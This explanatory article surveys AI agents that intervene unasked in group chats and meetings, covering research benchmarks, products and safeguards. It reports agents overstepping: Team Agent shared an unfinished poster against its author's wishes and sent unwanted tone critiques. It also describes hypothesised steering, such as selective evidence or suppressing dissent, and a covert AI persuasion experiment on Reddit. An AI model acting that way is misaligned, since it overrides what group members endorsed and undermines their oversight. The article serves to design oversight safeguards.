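# Safeguards for AI agents that intervene unasked in group work: transparency, logging, contestability and limits on authority

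## What is a proactive group agent, and which safeguards does it need?

A proactive group agent is an AI agent that can speak or act unasked in a conversation or workspace that several people use, such as a team chat, a video meeting or a set of shared documents. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which waits for its user to type a question, it follows conversations between people who are addressing one another and may interject.

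A proactive group agent may also do much more than that. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an experimental agent built by Google researchers and developers. More than 20 teams in a large technology company used it over five months. On request, it commented on bug reports or summarised chats for people who had been away. Its developers also designed it to act unasked by filing bug reports based on chat conversations, scheduling a meeting when the chat suggested the team needed one, opening a project document after a brainstorm, and nudging people to take a derailing conversation elsewhere. It could also send private messages and react with emojis. These unasked actions are all interventions, a term that covers anything an agent does on its own initiative that affects the group.

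For example, five colleagues might be choosing a launch date in their team's channel. After 39 messages, most of them favour the second Tuesday in March. The agent then posts, unasked, that nobody has booked the security review. This may save the launch, or it may be a nuisance because the product manager arranged the review by phone that morning. Either way, the five colleagues now have to deal with it.

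### Silence or a message, at every turn

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, put this behaviour into formal terms. (ProACT is their framework for an agent that looks for trouble in a group's discussion and speaks up when it finds some.) After $t$ messages the agent has in view the history $H_t = (x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Each $x_i$ is a pair $(s_i, c_i)$, meaning who spoke and what that person wrote. The agent then picks an action

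$$a_t \in \{\varnothing, u_t\},$$

where $\varnothing$ is silence and $u_t$ is a message that the whole group can see. It makes the choice afresh at every turn. In the launch channel the agent has therefore chosen 39 times before its message appears, and 38 of those choices were silences that nobody noticed.

On this definition, speaking is appropriate only if the history contains evidence of a breakdown that warrants an intervention, the message fits that breakdown, and the message is likely to help the group along without disrupting a productive discussion. A breakdown is a state in which the group may lose progress, shared understanding, coordination or fair participation unless someone repairs the problem in time. Disagreement counts only if it blocks the work. Yang and colleagues list eight kinds of breakdown, two of which would fit message 40. One is a "forgotten constraint", where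 people overlook an earlier requirement or deadline, and the other is a "risky commitment", where they move towards a decision with risks or approvals still open. If the colleagues were already arranging the review themselves, the agent should keep quiet, even though its remark would be true.

This is narrower than what the agents now on sale can do. The only action it allows besides silence is one visible message, which rules out private notes, edits and invitations. The agent also sees only the conversation. In the example, it could know that nobody had mentioned booking the review, but to know that nobody had booked it, the agent would need somebody to give it access to a calendar or a ticket system.

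Research on agents in live group discussions started with reactive agents, which are closer to chatbots. In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Unanimous AI had small groups pick baseball players for a team roster, and included one such agent, called "Infobot", in half of the trials. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) goes further by placing proactive agents in teams of human forecasters.

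### What a group adds

When an agent has only one user, that person sets the goal, grants the permissions and lives with the result. Economists call such a person a principal, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that today's language models are designed for exactly one. The usual message format has one slot each for the system's instructions, the user and the assistant. When five people talk, developers have to put all their messages in the user's slot and label them by name.

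For several principals the paper replaces the single goal with a weighted sum:

$$S(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a).$$

Here $U_i(a)$ measures how well an action $a$ serves person $i$, given that person's private context and level of authority. The weight $w_i$ sets how much that person's interests count. The agent should take the action with the highest total $S(a)$ among those that an explicit policy permits. The policy covers, for example, who overrides whom and who may learn what.

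The weights are difficult to set because they come from outside the formula. The ranking is obvious in one of the paper's test cases, where a chief executive orders a halt to new development while an engineer asks the same agent to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. It is less obvious in the launch channel, where the product manager wants an early date and an engineer wants a safe release. The formula doesn't determine whose wish should count for more. An administrator (the person who configures the agent) or a company policy may have decided this, or nobody may have. If nobody has, the paper warns, a model may side with whoever words a request most assertively.

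Group members can disagree even about when an agent should speak, so no single member's view can stand in for the rest. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants reviewed typed conversations they had just held in groups of two to four and marked where each of 384 helpful messages should have gone. For 77% of the messages, everyone in the group found some stretch of the conversation acceptable, but the whole group agreed on the best moment for only 30%. A group of five would presumably agree even less often.

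A group agent can also affect people who never wanted it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) discusses OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent that its user connects to messaging accounts and other tools. One employee can link such an agent to a shared Slack workspace or team calendar without exceeding their permissions. The agent can then combine information about colleagues' comments, schedules and working relationships, and the colleagues may not know.

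Asking group members before adding an agent offers limited protection, because they may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a personalised agent, Liv, that its first author added to a group chat, sometimes after asking people individually and sometimes without asking. Those who agreed to "an AI in the chat" tended to picture something like a private ChatGPT, whose memory belongs to the person talking to it. They could not tell what information Liv already had stored, or whether a remark came from its owner's intentions or the agent's own initiative. The Team Agent trial was stricter, requiring every team member to sign an opt-in agreement before the agent joined, but a signature does not correct that kind of misunderstanding either.

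According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on people affected by someone else's assistant, the measures researchers have built chiefly control what a device senses, captures or shares, for example by filtering out bystanders' voices. Such filters would not help with message 40, where the colleagues' problem is what the agent tells them.

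### Agents already in use

OpenAI was the first to bring the idea to a mass audience. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025, and a week later OpenAI began opening the feature to logged-in users worldwide. A user could invite up to twenty people by link. ChatGPT followed the conversation and chose when to respond and when to stay quiet, and it could react with emojis. Anyone who wanted a definite answer could mention it by name. From 9 July 2026 nobody could start or join a group chat, and existing chats were to become read-only. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives a simpler product as the reason, so the closure doesn't show whether groups liked the interruptions.

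Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 as a beta for business customers in Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat app. Reuters described the launch as part of a wider contest among AI start-ups for corporate customers (*Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). One Claude serves everybody in a channel. It has an agent identity, meaning accounts and permissions that belong to the agent rather than to any one user (Anthropic, *How Claude Tag works*). An administrator attaches these to a scope, which can be a single channel, a workspace or the whole organisation. Anyone in the channel can tag the agent to give it a task, and any colleague can redirect the task by replying in the thread.

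How freely Claude Tag speaks unasked has changed within half a year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), if "ambient" behaviour was enabled, Claude would flag relevant information from other channels and connected tools, and follow up on threads that had gone quiet. At first, a small classifier looked at each new message in isolation and made a yes-or-no decision. On 13 August, Anthropic announced in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) that it had removed the classifier. The model itself now reads the wider channel and chooses whether to reply briefly, do longer work in a thread, pass the message on to work already under way, or stay silent. In Anthropic's example, an engineer named Priya has a theory about a bug, and another named Devon has the evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, but Claude connects their messages and opens an investigation.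 Anthropic estimates that the change made Claude roughly 30% better at judging when to respond.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, *When Claude responds*, "Respond automatically" is the default in channels where Claude is a member. Claude reads untagged messages there and usually does nothing. It starts a longer investigation from an untagged message only if someone in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work, so Priya and Devon would now need a colleague's standing instruction to get their investigations. When Claude sees a next step it could take for someone, it may make the offer in a reply that everyone can read or on a card that only one person can see. In the launch channel, an agent of this kind could raise the missing security review with the product manager alone, without the other four knowing.

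Slack Code, which Slack launched on 20 August 2026, is a less clear case. It gives AI agents their own channels for longer jobs. According to Slack (2026), such a channel grows out of an existing conversation and keeps its context, so that a team can oversee the work. The agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's coding agent Devin. Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, reports that the work begins when someone tags an agent, so Slack Code is primarily a shared tool and only partly proactive. Once running, though, an agent takes steps that nobody individually requested. In the demonstration Nuñez describes, Devin identified the person responsible for the faulty code and tagged them in the thread. Salesforce also offers Slackbot, which Qadri and colleagues count among the products that vendors position as proactive "teammates".

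Microsoft is moving more slowly. In September 2025 it announced a channel agent for Teams, which Office 365 IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) describes as a tool for analysing and reporting on a channel's discussions. Microsoft plans to introduce unasked intervention in February 2027, according to its *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026). Its meeting assistant, Facilitator, will then pick up factual questions that nobody answers, search the web and post a reply in the meeting chat. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting. One participant with the right licence has to add Facilitator, after which everyone in the meeting receives its answers, including people from other companies. This is a mild form of the one-sided consent in the OpenClaw case.

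Google's public product is still a chatbot rather than a proactive agent. Collab365's *Google moves Gemini into Chat and retires the side panel* describes Ask Gemini, which began to appear inside Google Chat on 26 August 2026, as an assistant for searching, drafting and catching up on threads.

### The risks, and four safeguards against them

The ProACT paper ends with a list of risks of using such agents in real teams. Some of these risks can arise without ill intent. People may start to defer to the agent, treat its interventions as authoritative, or rely on it to organise their disagreements. For example, the five colleagues would be deferring to the agent if they dropped the March date as soon as message 40 appeared, without checking whether the review was really missing.

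The more serious worry is steering, which means moving a group towards an outcome its members have not endorsed. Yang and colleagues name several ways an agent can do this. It can select its evidence, for example by telling the launch channel that the review is missing but not that the security team has a free slot on Thursday. It can frame the options unevenly, as "launch unreviewed" against "launch safely". It can suppress dissent, for example by mistaking an engineer's repeated objection for a discussion going in circles and proposing that everyone move on. This case is troubling because breaking such loops is one of the services ProACT is meant to provide. An agent can also draw people into working towards a goal they never adopted. For example, a year of reminders that all favour caution would make a fast team slow, though no single message would look out of place.

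So far these are conjectures. ProACT's tests used excerpts from existing and synthetic conversations, with another language model as the judge, so no group ever reacted to an intervention or had the chance to defer to one. The paper acknowledges this and calls for experiments with people and audits of live deployments. In a single sentence, it also calls for four safeguards in real deployments: transparency, logging, contestability, and limits on the agent's role or authority, so that users can "recognize, challenge, or disable" its interventions.

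Transparency here means that people can tell that an agent acted, which agent it was, in what role, and on what grounds. A colleague who mistakes an agent's message for a note from the security team will give it too much weight and, if it turns out to be false, will complain to the wrong people.

Logging produces an intervention log, a stored record of what the agent did, when, on what evidence and with whose permission. The log also helps people recognize an intervention later, such as those who come to the channel after a week and want to know why the date moved, and it provides evidence for a challenge. Contestability means that people affected by an intervention can, in practice, dispute it and get it reviewed, corrected or undone. For example, the product manager who booked the review by phone needs a way to correct the record before someone reschedules the launch.

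An authority constraint limits in advance what the agent may read or do, what role it may claim, or whose instructions it follows. Without access to the calendar, the agent could not have claimed that the review was missing, and without permission to post unasked, it would have said nothing at message 40. The most similar safeguard is the ability to disable the agent, since an agent with no permissions is in effect off.

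Still, none of the four safeguards is an off switch, and the person who wants one often doesn't set the permissions. In both Claude Tag and Team Agent, an administrator decides what the agent can reach by default, but the colleague who wants it quiet at message 41 may be an ordinary member or a guest from outside the company. Both products therefore give members separate controls. Any member can switch off Claude's automatic replies in a channel unless an administrator has locked the setting, and Team Agent's users could remove it from the chat.

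## What goes wrong when an agent decides for itself when to speak?

How much a group needs safeguards depends on how often its agent gets things wrong, and in what way. Google's trial of Team Agent provides evidence from everyday work. The agent produced more than 11,000 responses over five months, but some were answers to requests, so the total doesn't show how often it intervened unasked. Qadri and colleagues studied its effects by interviewing 17 people from 11 of the 20-odd teams in June and July 2026. The interviewers had not helped build the agent. They sought out both people who liked it and people who disliked it, and asked everyone for one occasion when it had helped and one when it had done harm.

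### Team Agent at work

Some of the most annoying episodes involved documents. Team Agent treated every file in a team's shared folder as equally current and reliable. When two versions of a text differed because the team had revised it, the agent assumed that one was wrong and left comments saying so. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to many notifications about errors that did not exist, and lost working time going through them. The agent also turned loose brainstorming in the chat into new project documents, which nobody opened. In the bug tracker, it tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, which an executive would not be expected to fix.

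One interviewee had told colleagues that a poster was coming along well and that they would see it soon. Team Agent found the unfinished poster in the team folder and posted the link, although the author did not want anyone to look at it yet. The agent's permissions covered the folder, so no technical rule prevented this, but the author had agreed only to storing the file there.

The agent was also bad at telling disagreement from conflict. When members of one team expressed different views, it announced that they seemed to want to talk about different things and offered to set up a meeting, although they were doing fine in the chat. Another interviewee pointed out that such offers mean someone has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted. After one sarcastic joke, the agent sent a private message objecting to the language and the mood.

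Even an emoji reaction from an agent could keep someone from getting help. When somebody asked for help in a team chat and the agent reacted to the thread, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, though the agent was not helping. The person who described this called it a "bystander effect".

Several interviewees felt watched. One moved sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat without the agent, and another set up a private space mainly to have somewhere of their own. A third suspected that the whole team was using its chat less.

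The same agent did some things very well, and one user called it a "lifesaver". It privately warned one person, who was glad of it, that their work had drifted from the team's plan. It found a bug in a way that one interviewee said no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged two people who were monopolising the conversation to continue in a side thread. It also suggested a meeting after a long back-and-forth in another chat, where the suggestion was welcome.

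The seventeen interviews show that these things happen, but not how often. Four of the interviewees had used the agent for only a week. The suspicion that people were writing less in the chat is a guess, since the study did not measure changes in anyone's behaviour. All the teams belonged to one company whose staff like to experiment with new AI tools, and staff at an accountancy firm or a hospital might react differently. Some of the paper's authors also built the agent, although the interviewers did not share the raw interviews with them.

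The agent responded in much the same way in both chats, by suggesting a meeting. A long exchange between several people looks similar from outside whether they are stuck or enjoying themselves. Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent could detect the structure of a conversation, such as how many messages people were sending, but often missed what the messages meant to the participants.

### ProACT's three steps

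ProACT is an attempt to make that distinction explicit. Yang and colleagues split the decision to speak into three steps, which the agent repeats after every message. First it diagnoses the conversation so far:

$$(b_t, z_t) = \text{Diagnose}(H_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the breakdown it detects, if any, and $z_t$ is 1 if the breakdown warrants an intervention and 0 otherwise. The two are separate because $z_t$ should be 0 when the group is already repairing the breakdown.

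If $z_t$ is 0, the agent stays silent. Otherwise, in the second step, it picks the skill that matches the breakdown, $k_t = r(b_t)$. A skill is a short set of written instructions for one kind of problem: when to use it, what evidence to look for, how to stay neutral, and what the reply should look like. If a discussion goes in circles, the agent names the trade-off that keeps coming back and suggests a simple way to decide. If the group has forgotten a constraint, the agent reminds them of it. In the third step, the agent follows the skill's instructions to write a brief message, $a_t = \pi_{k_t}(H_t)$. The group sees only this message, not the diagnosis or the name of the skill.

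To test the method, the researchers collected 3,244 points in conversations at which an agent could speak or stay silent. Of these, 2,444 came from real discussions in public GitHub threads about software problems and in meeting transcripts. The other 800 came from synthetic conversations with planted breakdowns. Several language models labelled each point "silence" or "intervention", and two doctoral students reviewed the cases where the models disagreed or the evidence was unclear. The researchers then balanced the set so that exactly half of the points called for an intervention.

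They ran each of five models on it in two ways. In "Direct Chat", the model wrote the next message directly, while in the other condition it followed ProACT's steps. GPT-5.4-Nano, a small model from OpenAI, judged the results. All five models did better with ProACT on every measure. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, improved the most, with its share of appropriate actions rising from 22% to 87%.

With GPT-5.4, the gains came from speaking less often on turns labelled for silence. Direct Chat spoke on all of these turns, and ProACT spoke on 39.3%. Direct Chat's figure is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because its whole task was to write a message. ProACT's figure is more informative, because the model spoke that often despite a procedure designed to keep it quiet.

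ProACT also stayed silent on some turns labelled for intervention. The judge accepted 83.5% of these silences and rejected 16.5%. The rejected silences made up 4.7% of all intervention turns, so ProACT was silent on $4.7 / 16.5 \approx 28.5\%$ of those turns and spoke on about 71%.

### Why rare occasions produce many false alarms

An agent that speaks on 71% of the turns that call for an intervention and 39% of those that don't does fairly well on a benchmark where half of all turns call for one. In most real chats that share is probably far lower. When few turns call for an intervention, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct interventions.

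Suppose that a team exchanges 200 messages and that an intervention would be right after only 5% of them. That leaves 10 turns on which the agent should speak and 190 on which it should keep quiet. At the rates above, ProACT would speak on $10 \times 0.71 \approx 7$ of the first kind and $190 \times 0.393 \approx 75$ of the second. In general, if a share $p$ of turns calls for an intervention, the share of the agent's messages that fall on such turns is

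$$\frac{0.71\,p}{0.71\,p + 0.393\,(1-p)}.$$

| Turns that call for an intervention | Messages on those turns (of 200) | Messages on other turns | Share of messages the labels support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the benchmark | 71 | 39 | 64% |
| 14% | 20 | 68 | 23% |
| 5% | 7 | 75 | 9% |

The 5% is an assumption. The 14% comes from the training set in *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), where the agent speaks on 29,710 of 216,799 turns. That figure isn't a real-world measurement either, because a language model wrote the conversations and was instructed to let the agent appear one to three times in each.

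The labels may also be too strict. On turns labelled for silence, the judge accepted 65.2% of Direct Chat's messages, and with ProACT it found fault with only 10.4% of the agent's choices. Applied to the 190 turns, that rate gives about 20 inappropriate choices. Some of these may have been silences, so at most about 20 of the 75 messages were inappropriate by the judge's standard. That upper limit is still well above the 7 messages sent on turns labelled as needing one.

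A live agent would probably do better than this, because ordinary chats contain plenty of turns such as "thanks, will do", after which any agent should find it easy to stay quiet, and because an agent that has just spoken can take that into account. But it would have to do much better. If 5% of turns call for a message, ProACT would have to speak on fewer than 4% of the turns that call for silence for half of its messages to fall on the right turns. That is about a tenth of its rate in the test. Microsoft expects its meeting assistant to post unasked answers less than once per meeting, and seems to have set its threshold with a similar concern in mind.

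### Choosing the moment live

ProACT's test is uncertain partly because it uses models to judge when people would want to hear from an agent. Wang and colleagues had the participants' own judgements for their benchmark, which appeared in October 2026. They could therefore take a message that somebody in the group considered useful and test only whether a model would deliver it at a good time. They tested 15 models in 28 configurations.

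When models could read the whole conversation before choosing where to place a message, they chose a turn that at least one participant considered ideal in 57.8% of cases, and one that at least one participant found acceptable in 92.7%. The models then saw the conversation one turn at a time, as a live agent would, and had to decide at each turn whether to post the message. A yes was final. The share of ideal placements fell to 19.0%. 46.4% of placements came before anyone in the group would have found the message acceptable, and only 1.0% came too late. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised the share of ideal placements only to 22.4%.

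Some of this follows from the task, because a live agent has to decide at every turn whether to speak, whereas a model with hindsight chooses only once. If the acceptable stretch opens at turn 25, the live agent has 24 earlier chances to intervene by mistake. Suppose it does so at 2.5% of turns, independently each time. The chance that it stays silent through all 24 is $0.975^{24} \approx 0.54$, so it speaks too early 46% of the time.

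People also found the live task hard. Paid volunteers who had not been in the conversations, and who earned a bonus for good placements, chose an ideal turn to speak 23.7% of the time and spoke too early 39.7% of the time. The 23.7% is slightly better than the average model's result, but the gap is about the size of the margin of error, which is between four and five points even on the larger of the paper's two sample sizes (331 placements). The best configuration, a version of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, and the worst did so 6.2% of the time.

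The models' written reasoning suggests one cause of their haste. In 92.8% of cases, a model justified speaking by saying that the message fitted the current topic. It explicitly considered waiting for a better moment in only 0.14%, even though the instructions gave the average length of these conversations as about 60 turns. In the launch channel, an agent that reasoned this way would mention the security review as soon as anyone said "launch".

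Earlier work found a cruder version of the same problem. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulated online discussions with a language model as facilitator, whose job was to keep the discussion civil and productive. After every comment, the facilitator could respond or stay silent, and it was told to act only when necessary. It intervened at nearly every opportunity, whichever strategy the researchers gave it. Only one model was noticeably more restrained. The participants were also simulated, and the models were compressed open-source ones, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

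A follow-up study, *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026), showed short excerpts from real discussions to ten experts and six open-source models, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts generally preferred to leave the discussion alone, while the models chose to intervene far too often. Small classifiers trained on records of human facilitation were more reliable than the language models, though still not very accurate. Anthropic estimates that without its classifier, Claude Tag is better at judging when to speak. The two results need not conflict, because that classifier saw only one message at a time, and Claude is probably a much better judge of conversation than the six open models.

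Training can also make a model too quiet. After Nama and colleagues trained models on examples of when to speak and when not to, the models missed about half of the interventions marked as needed in the data. A second round of training, which used rewards with different weights for interruptions and missed interventions, reduced the misses to about 19–22%. Someone has to choose those weights, and a team that hates interruptions would choose differently from one that has just missed a deadline.

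An agent that speaks at the wrong time can undo an agreement people have already reached. In *Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 16 groups of three students or staff twenty minutes to agree on a film or an activity. ChatGPT facilitated one of each group's two discussions. It was supposed to collect ideas first and then help the group settle on one, but it kept asking for ideas until the end. One group had already agreed when the new suggestions split it again, and too little time was left to find another choice that suited everyone. In one session ChatGPT said nothing for eight minutes and then tried to open a discussion that was already well under way. In others it answered every comment. Participants' ratings of ChatGPT were less consistently high than their ratings of a simple alternative that posted three prewritten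 messages, at the start, after 10 minutes and after 17.

An agent can avoid these failures. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* tested an agent that looked up facts and posted them unasked while groups of four or five predicted the results of baseball games. The agent scored how urgently the group needed a fact and weighed this against how long ago it had last spoken, so minor points had to wait. Groups picked the winner in 76.4% of cases with the agent and 60.0% without it. People talked as much as before, and 82% of those who answered a survey called the agent's contributions timely. The agent made no reliable difference to predictions of total runs.

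The study comes mostly from Unanimous AI, the company that sells the platform, and its setting made the agent's job easier. Everyone had the same short task, and the missing facts were on the public web. The groups had no shared history, unfinished work or senior executive in the room. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) did find that people contributed less with a language-model facilitator. Groups of three took about 10 to 14 turns per round with one, against 15 without.

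### Which errors would better timing remove?

Better timing would help most where a message is sensible but comes at the wrong moment, such as Team Agent's offer of a meeting or ChatGPT's request for more ideas after a group has agreed. An agent that considered waiting and tracked both the stage of the discussion and how recently it had spoken would avoid many of these messages, and a good part of the 75 unnecessary ones in the calculation above. Because the models are improving quickly, developers can probably solve this part of the problem without much help from the group.

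Better timing would not have helped, however, when Team Agent marked correct documents as wrong. The developers needed to find all of its comments, see what it had based them on, and undo them together, which takes a log and a way of correcting the agent. The link to the poster might have been welcome a week later, but only the poster's author knew that and had no reason to mention it in the chat beforehand. A rule that the agent must ask a file's owner before sharing it would have worked even if the agent did not know how the author felt, and a limit on whom the agent may tag would have kept it from tagging the vice-president.

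Transparency is needed to prevent confusion like that caused by the misleading emoji. Colleagues need to see at a glance that software posted the reaction and that nobody has taken on the request. The same emoji would have misled them just as much if it had been posted a minute later. Better timing also wouldn't help people who feel watched, since even an agent that never speaks out of turn reads every message to decide whether to speak. People who want to discuss a job candidate in private need limits on what the agent reads, or a way to remove it from the conversation.

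Some disagreements about timing have no correct answer for a model to learn. For nearly a quarter of the messages that Wang and colleagues studied, no moment suited everyone. Posting such a message will displease somebody, and withholding it may displease somebody else. A better model can predict these reactions more accurately, but the group or its administrator still has to decide whose preference counts. And if an agent is steering the group, better timing will make it more persuasive.

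## How can people tell that an agent has intervened, and why?

When message 40 appears in the launch channel, the five colleagues need to know four things to decide how seriously to take it: whether an agent in the channel reads what they write, whether the agent or someone from the security team posted the message, whether the agent is supposed to take notes or criticise the plan, and why it is raising the review now. A product can make one of these clear and leave people guessing about the others. For example, Team Agent's emoji came from its own account, but colleagues still took it to mean that somebody was helping.

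An announcement on the day the agent arrives is not enough. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented failures of AI agents by the stage at which the interaction between agent and people went wrong. They started from older design guidelines with an opening stage in which a system explains what it is and what it can do before anyone relies on it. They had to merge this stage into the next one because, with agents, these matters remained unsettled during the work. Some of the harm also reached people who had never used the agent and had presumably seen no introduction.

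### Is an agent listening?

Jarvis, an experimental agent from the University of Washington and the University of Tokyo, joins video meetings and corrects factual mistakes aloud. It makes its presence obvious by appearing in the list of participants under its own name and having its own video tile (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, *Jarvis*, 2026). A symbol next to its name changes from an ear to a thought bubble to a speaking head, which shows people at a glance what the agent is doing.

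Text channels rarely show whether an agent is reading. Claude Tag joins a channel as a member, but it may not be following the conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude stops reading a channel's general traffic after more than ten days without a tag or a post of its own, or when enough messages have accumulated since it last posted. It doesn't announce that it has stopped. It can also find messages in channels it has never joined, because its search covers all public channels in the workspace by default. People who leave Claude out of a public channel may therefore still see their remarks appear in its answers elsewhere.

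Claude does announce some changes in its status, as the administrators' documentation from Anthropic sets out:

| What happens | What the channel sees |
|---|---|
| The first guest joins a channel where Claude had been replying, or the last guest leaves | A short notice of how Claude will now respond |
| The same, in a channel shared across workspaces or with another company | No such notice |
| Someone tags Claude in a channel where an administrator has switched it off | A notice that it is off, or nothing if another company shares the channel |
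| Claude stops reading a channel because of inactivity or message volume | Nothing |

The guest notices explain to members why Claude has gone quiet or started answering differently. They are less useful as a warning to the guest. According to the documentation, Claude posts them only under the two stricter guest settings, not when an owner has given it full access. Claude is off by default in channels shared with another company, but an administrator can turn it on. It then receives untagged messages from the other company's staff as background, without notifying them. They can discover the agent from the member list or its posts, but they are the people least likely to know how it works.

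Sending a notice at every change would also have a drawback, because members would soon stop reading the notices in a channel where contractors come and go every week. A permanent line at the top of the channel, stating whether an agent is reading, would take less attention, and people who join later would also see it.

### Whose message is it?

Claude's messages in Slack carry an "APP" badge beside the name, as Anthropic's walkthrough shows. Replies from a session working on a task appear under a name such as "Claude [debugging a failing deploy]", while short unprompted remarks appear under "Claude" alone. Readers can take in these labels with almost no effort. But the plain name covers everything Claude posts from its general presence in the channel, so a latecomer can't tell from it whether anyone asked for the remark.

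Emoji reactions are harder to label, because a chat app typically shows only the emoji and a count until someone hovers over it to see who reacted. Qadri and colleagues recommend distinct visual markers for actions that an AI starts, and an emoji in a different colour would be one. A fixed meaning would also help, because Team Agent's users had to guess what its reactions meant. When someone tags Claude, for example, its emoji means that it has picked up the message, and an indicator with a stop button appears once longer work begins. In shared documents, each of the agent's edits and comments needs its own mark, or people who want to check them will have trouble separating them from their colleagues'.

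Some interventions leave nothing in the channel that could be marked as an intervention. When Claude passes a message to work happening in another thread, it posts nothing where the message appeared. Any consequences appear in the other thread, which the person who wrote the message may not be following.

A covert experiment on Reddit showed that people can fail to notice AI writing when nobody discloses it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as ordinary users, some with invented life stories, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. According to the researchers' draft, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, and no user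 voiced a suspicion that an AI had written them. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

The experiment is good evidence that people won't reliably spot an unlabelled agent by its style. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a label, because no comparison group saw the same comments labelled. The human comments were not a matched comparison either, since their writers chose which posts to answer.

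A group can also know that software is speaking without knowing whose opinion it is voicing. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) tested SecondVoice, which gives people in mixed-reality headsets a shared virtual character named Bob. A participant who is reluctant to speak up can privately pick a point from suggestions, and Bob says it aloud in his own voice without naming the participant. Eight of 16 participants reported using Bob for something they had not said themselves, compared with three who did so with an anonymous text board. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance.

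Bob spoke 13 times, and three of his remarks led to exchanges among several people. But one participant argued aloud for a candidate and then had Bob agree, which would have sounded like independent support to the other three people at the table. They knew that Bob's points came from participants, but not that this one came from the person who had just spoken. A label such as "on behalf of someone in this group" wouldn't have helped, and naming the author would have defeated the purpose. The software could have refused to let anyone use Bob to second their own opinion.

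### Coach, critic or note-taker

Team Agent did office chores and also coached people on how they communicated. Its users disagreed about its role, comparing it to a "talkative intern", a "failing apprentice" and a new hire. The role matters because people take a comment on their tone differently from an intern than from a manager. One interviewee thought such feedback should come only from a manager. Another, a manager, could imagine welcoming it from the agent if no colleague dared to speak up. After the agent's private messages about tone, one user felt a "need to be super positive all the time".

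A statement of the agent's role could set expectations before it first intervenes. In the launch channel, the statement might tell people that the agent compares plans with the release checklist and does not assess anyone's conduct. Each newcomer can read this in a few seconds and needs to do so only once, unless the agent's job changes. If an administrator later adds coaching, for example, the old statement becomes misleading, and members need to hear about the change.

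Another option is to give each role its own agent. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, discuss a proposed design with four agents for group decisions. One, the Coach, teaches members how to make a decision, and another, the Arbiter, coordinates the process and supplies important information. Members could then tell from an agent's name which role its message served, but they would have to tell four agents apart. Neither a name nor a statement proves that an agent is competent in its role, and an agent can claim credentials it doesn't have.

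### How Jarvis backs up a correction

Jarvis addresses the fourth question, why the agent is speaking, by speaking only to correct or supply facts from a document that the group shared with it before the meeting, so people can check the basis for what it says. It first splits the document into numbered sentences. After each turn, a language model judges whether someone has misstated a fact, needs one that the document contains, or has attributed something to the document that isn't there. A parallel check assesses whether the participants have already fixed an earlier problem.

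Jarvis then waits. A counter $n$ goes up by one each time the model detects the same unresolved problem, and returns to zero if the model decides that the point is in order after all. The agent may speak only when

$$n \geq \tau,$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default, so the first sign of a mistake never triggers a correction. If somebody repairs the mistake in the meantime, Jarvis drops the matter.

Before Jarvis speaks, its model has to give the numbers of the sentences that support its answer. The software looks up the original text and discards any number that doesn't match a sentence. If no valid sentence is left, Jarvis says nothing. Otherwise it names the topic, states the fact and gives the page, while the shared screen scrolls to the passage and marks it with an arrow. Jarvis keeps corrections to about 25 words because everyone in the meeting has to listen to them.

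Oh and colleagues first tested this on synthetic conversations about 180 research papers, with 4,320 planted events. Jarvis responded to 90.6% of the open questions that the paper could answer and to 76.9% of the uncorrected false claims. Its responses were at least partly right 97.0% of the time for questions and 95.3% for false claims. Once speakers had corrected their own mistake, it stayed silent in 96.8% of cases. Without the wait and the check for corrections, it spoke before the speakers corrected themselves in 80% of cases.

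Jarvis also rarely spoke when there was nothing to say. In the 180 60-turn conversations without an error or an open question, it spoke 51 times, or about once in 212 turns. This is far better than ProACT's 39% on turns labelled for silence, but Jarvis has an easier decision to make, because whether a number matches a document is a much clearer question than whether a group is stuck.

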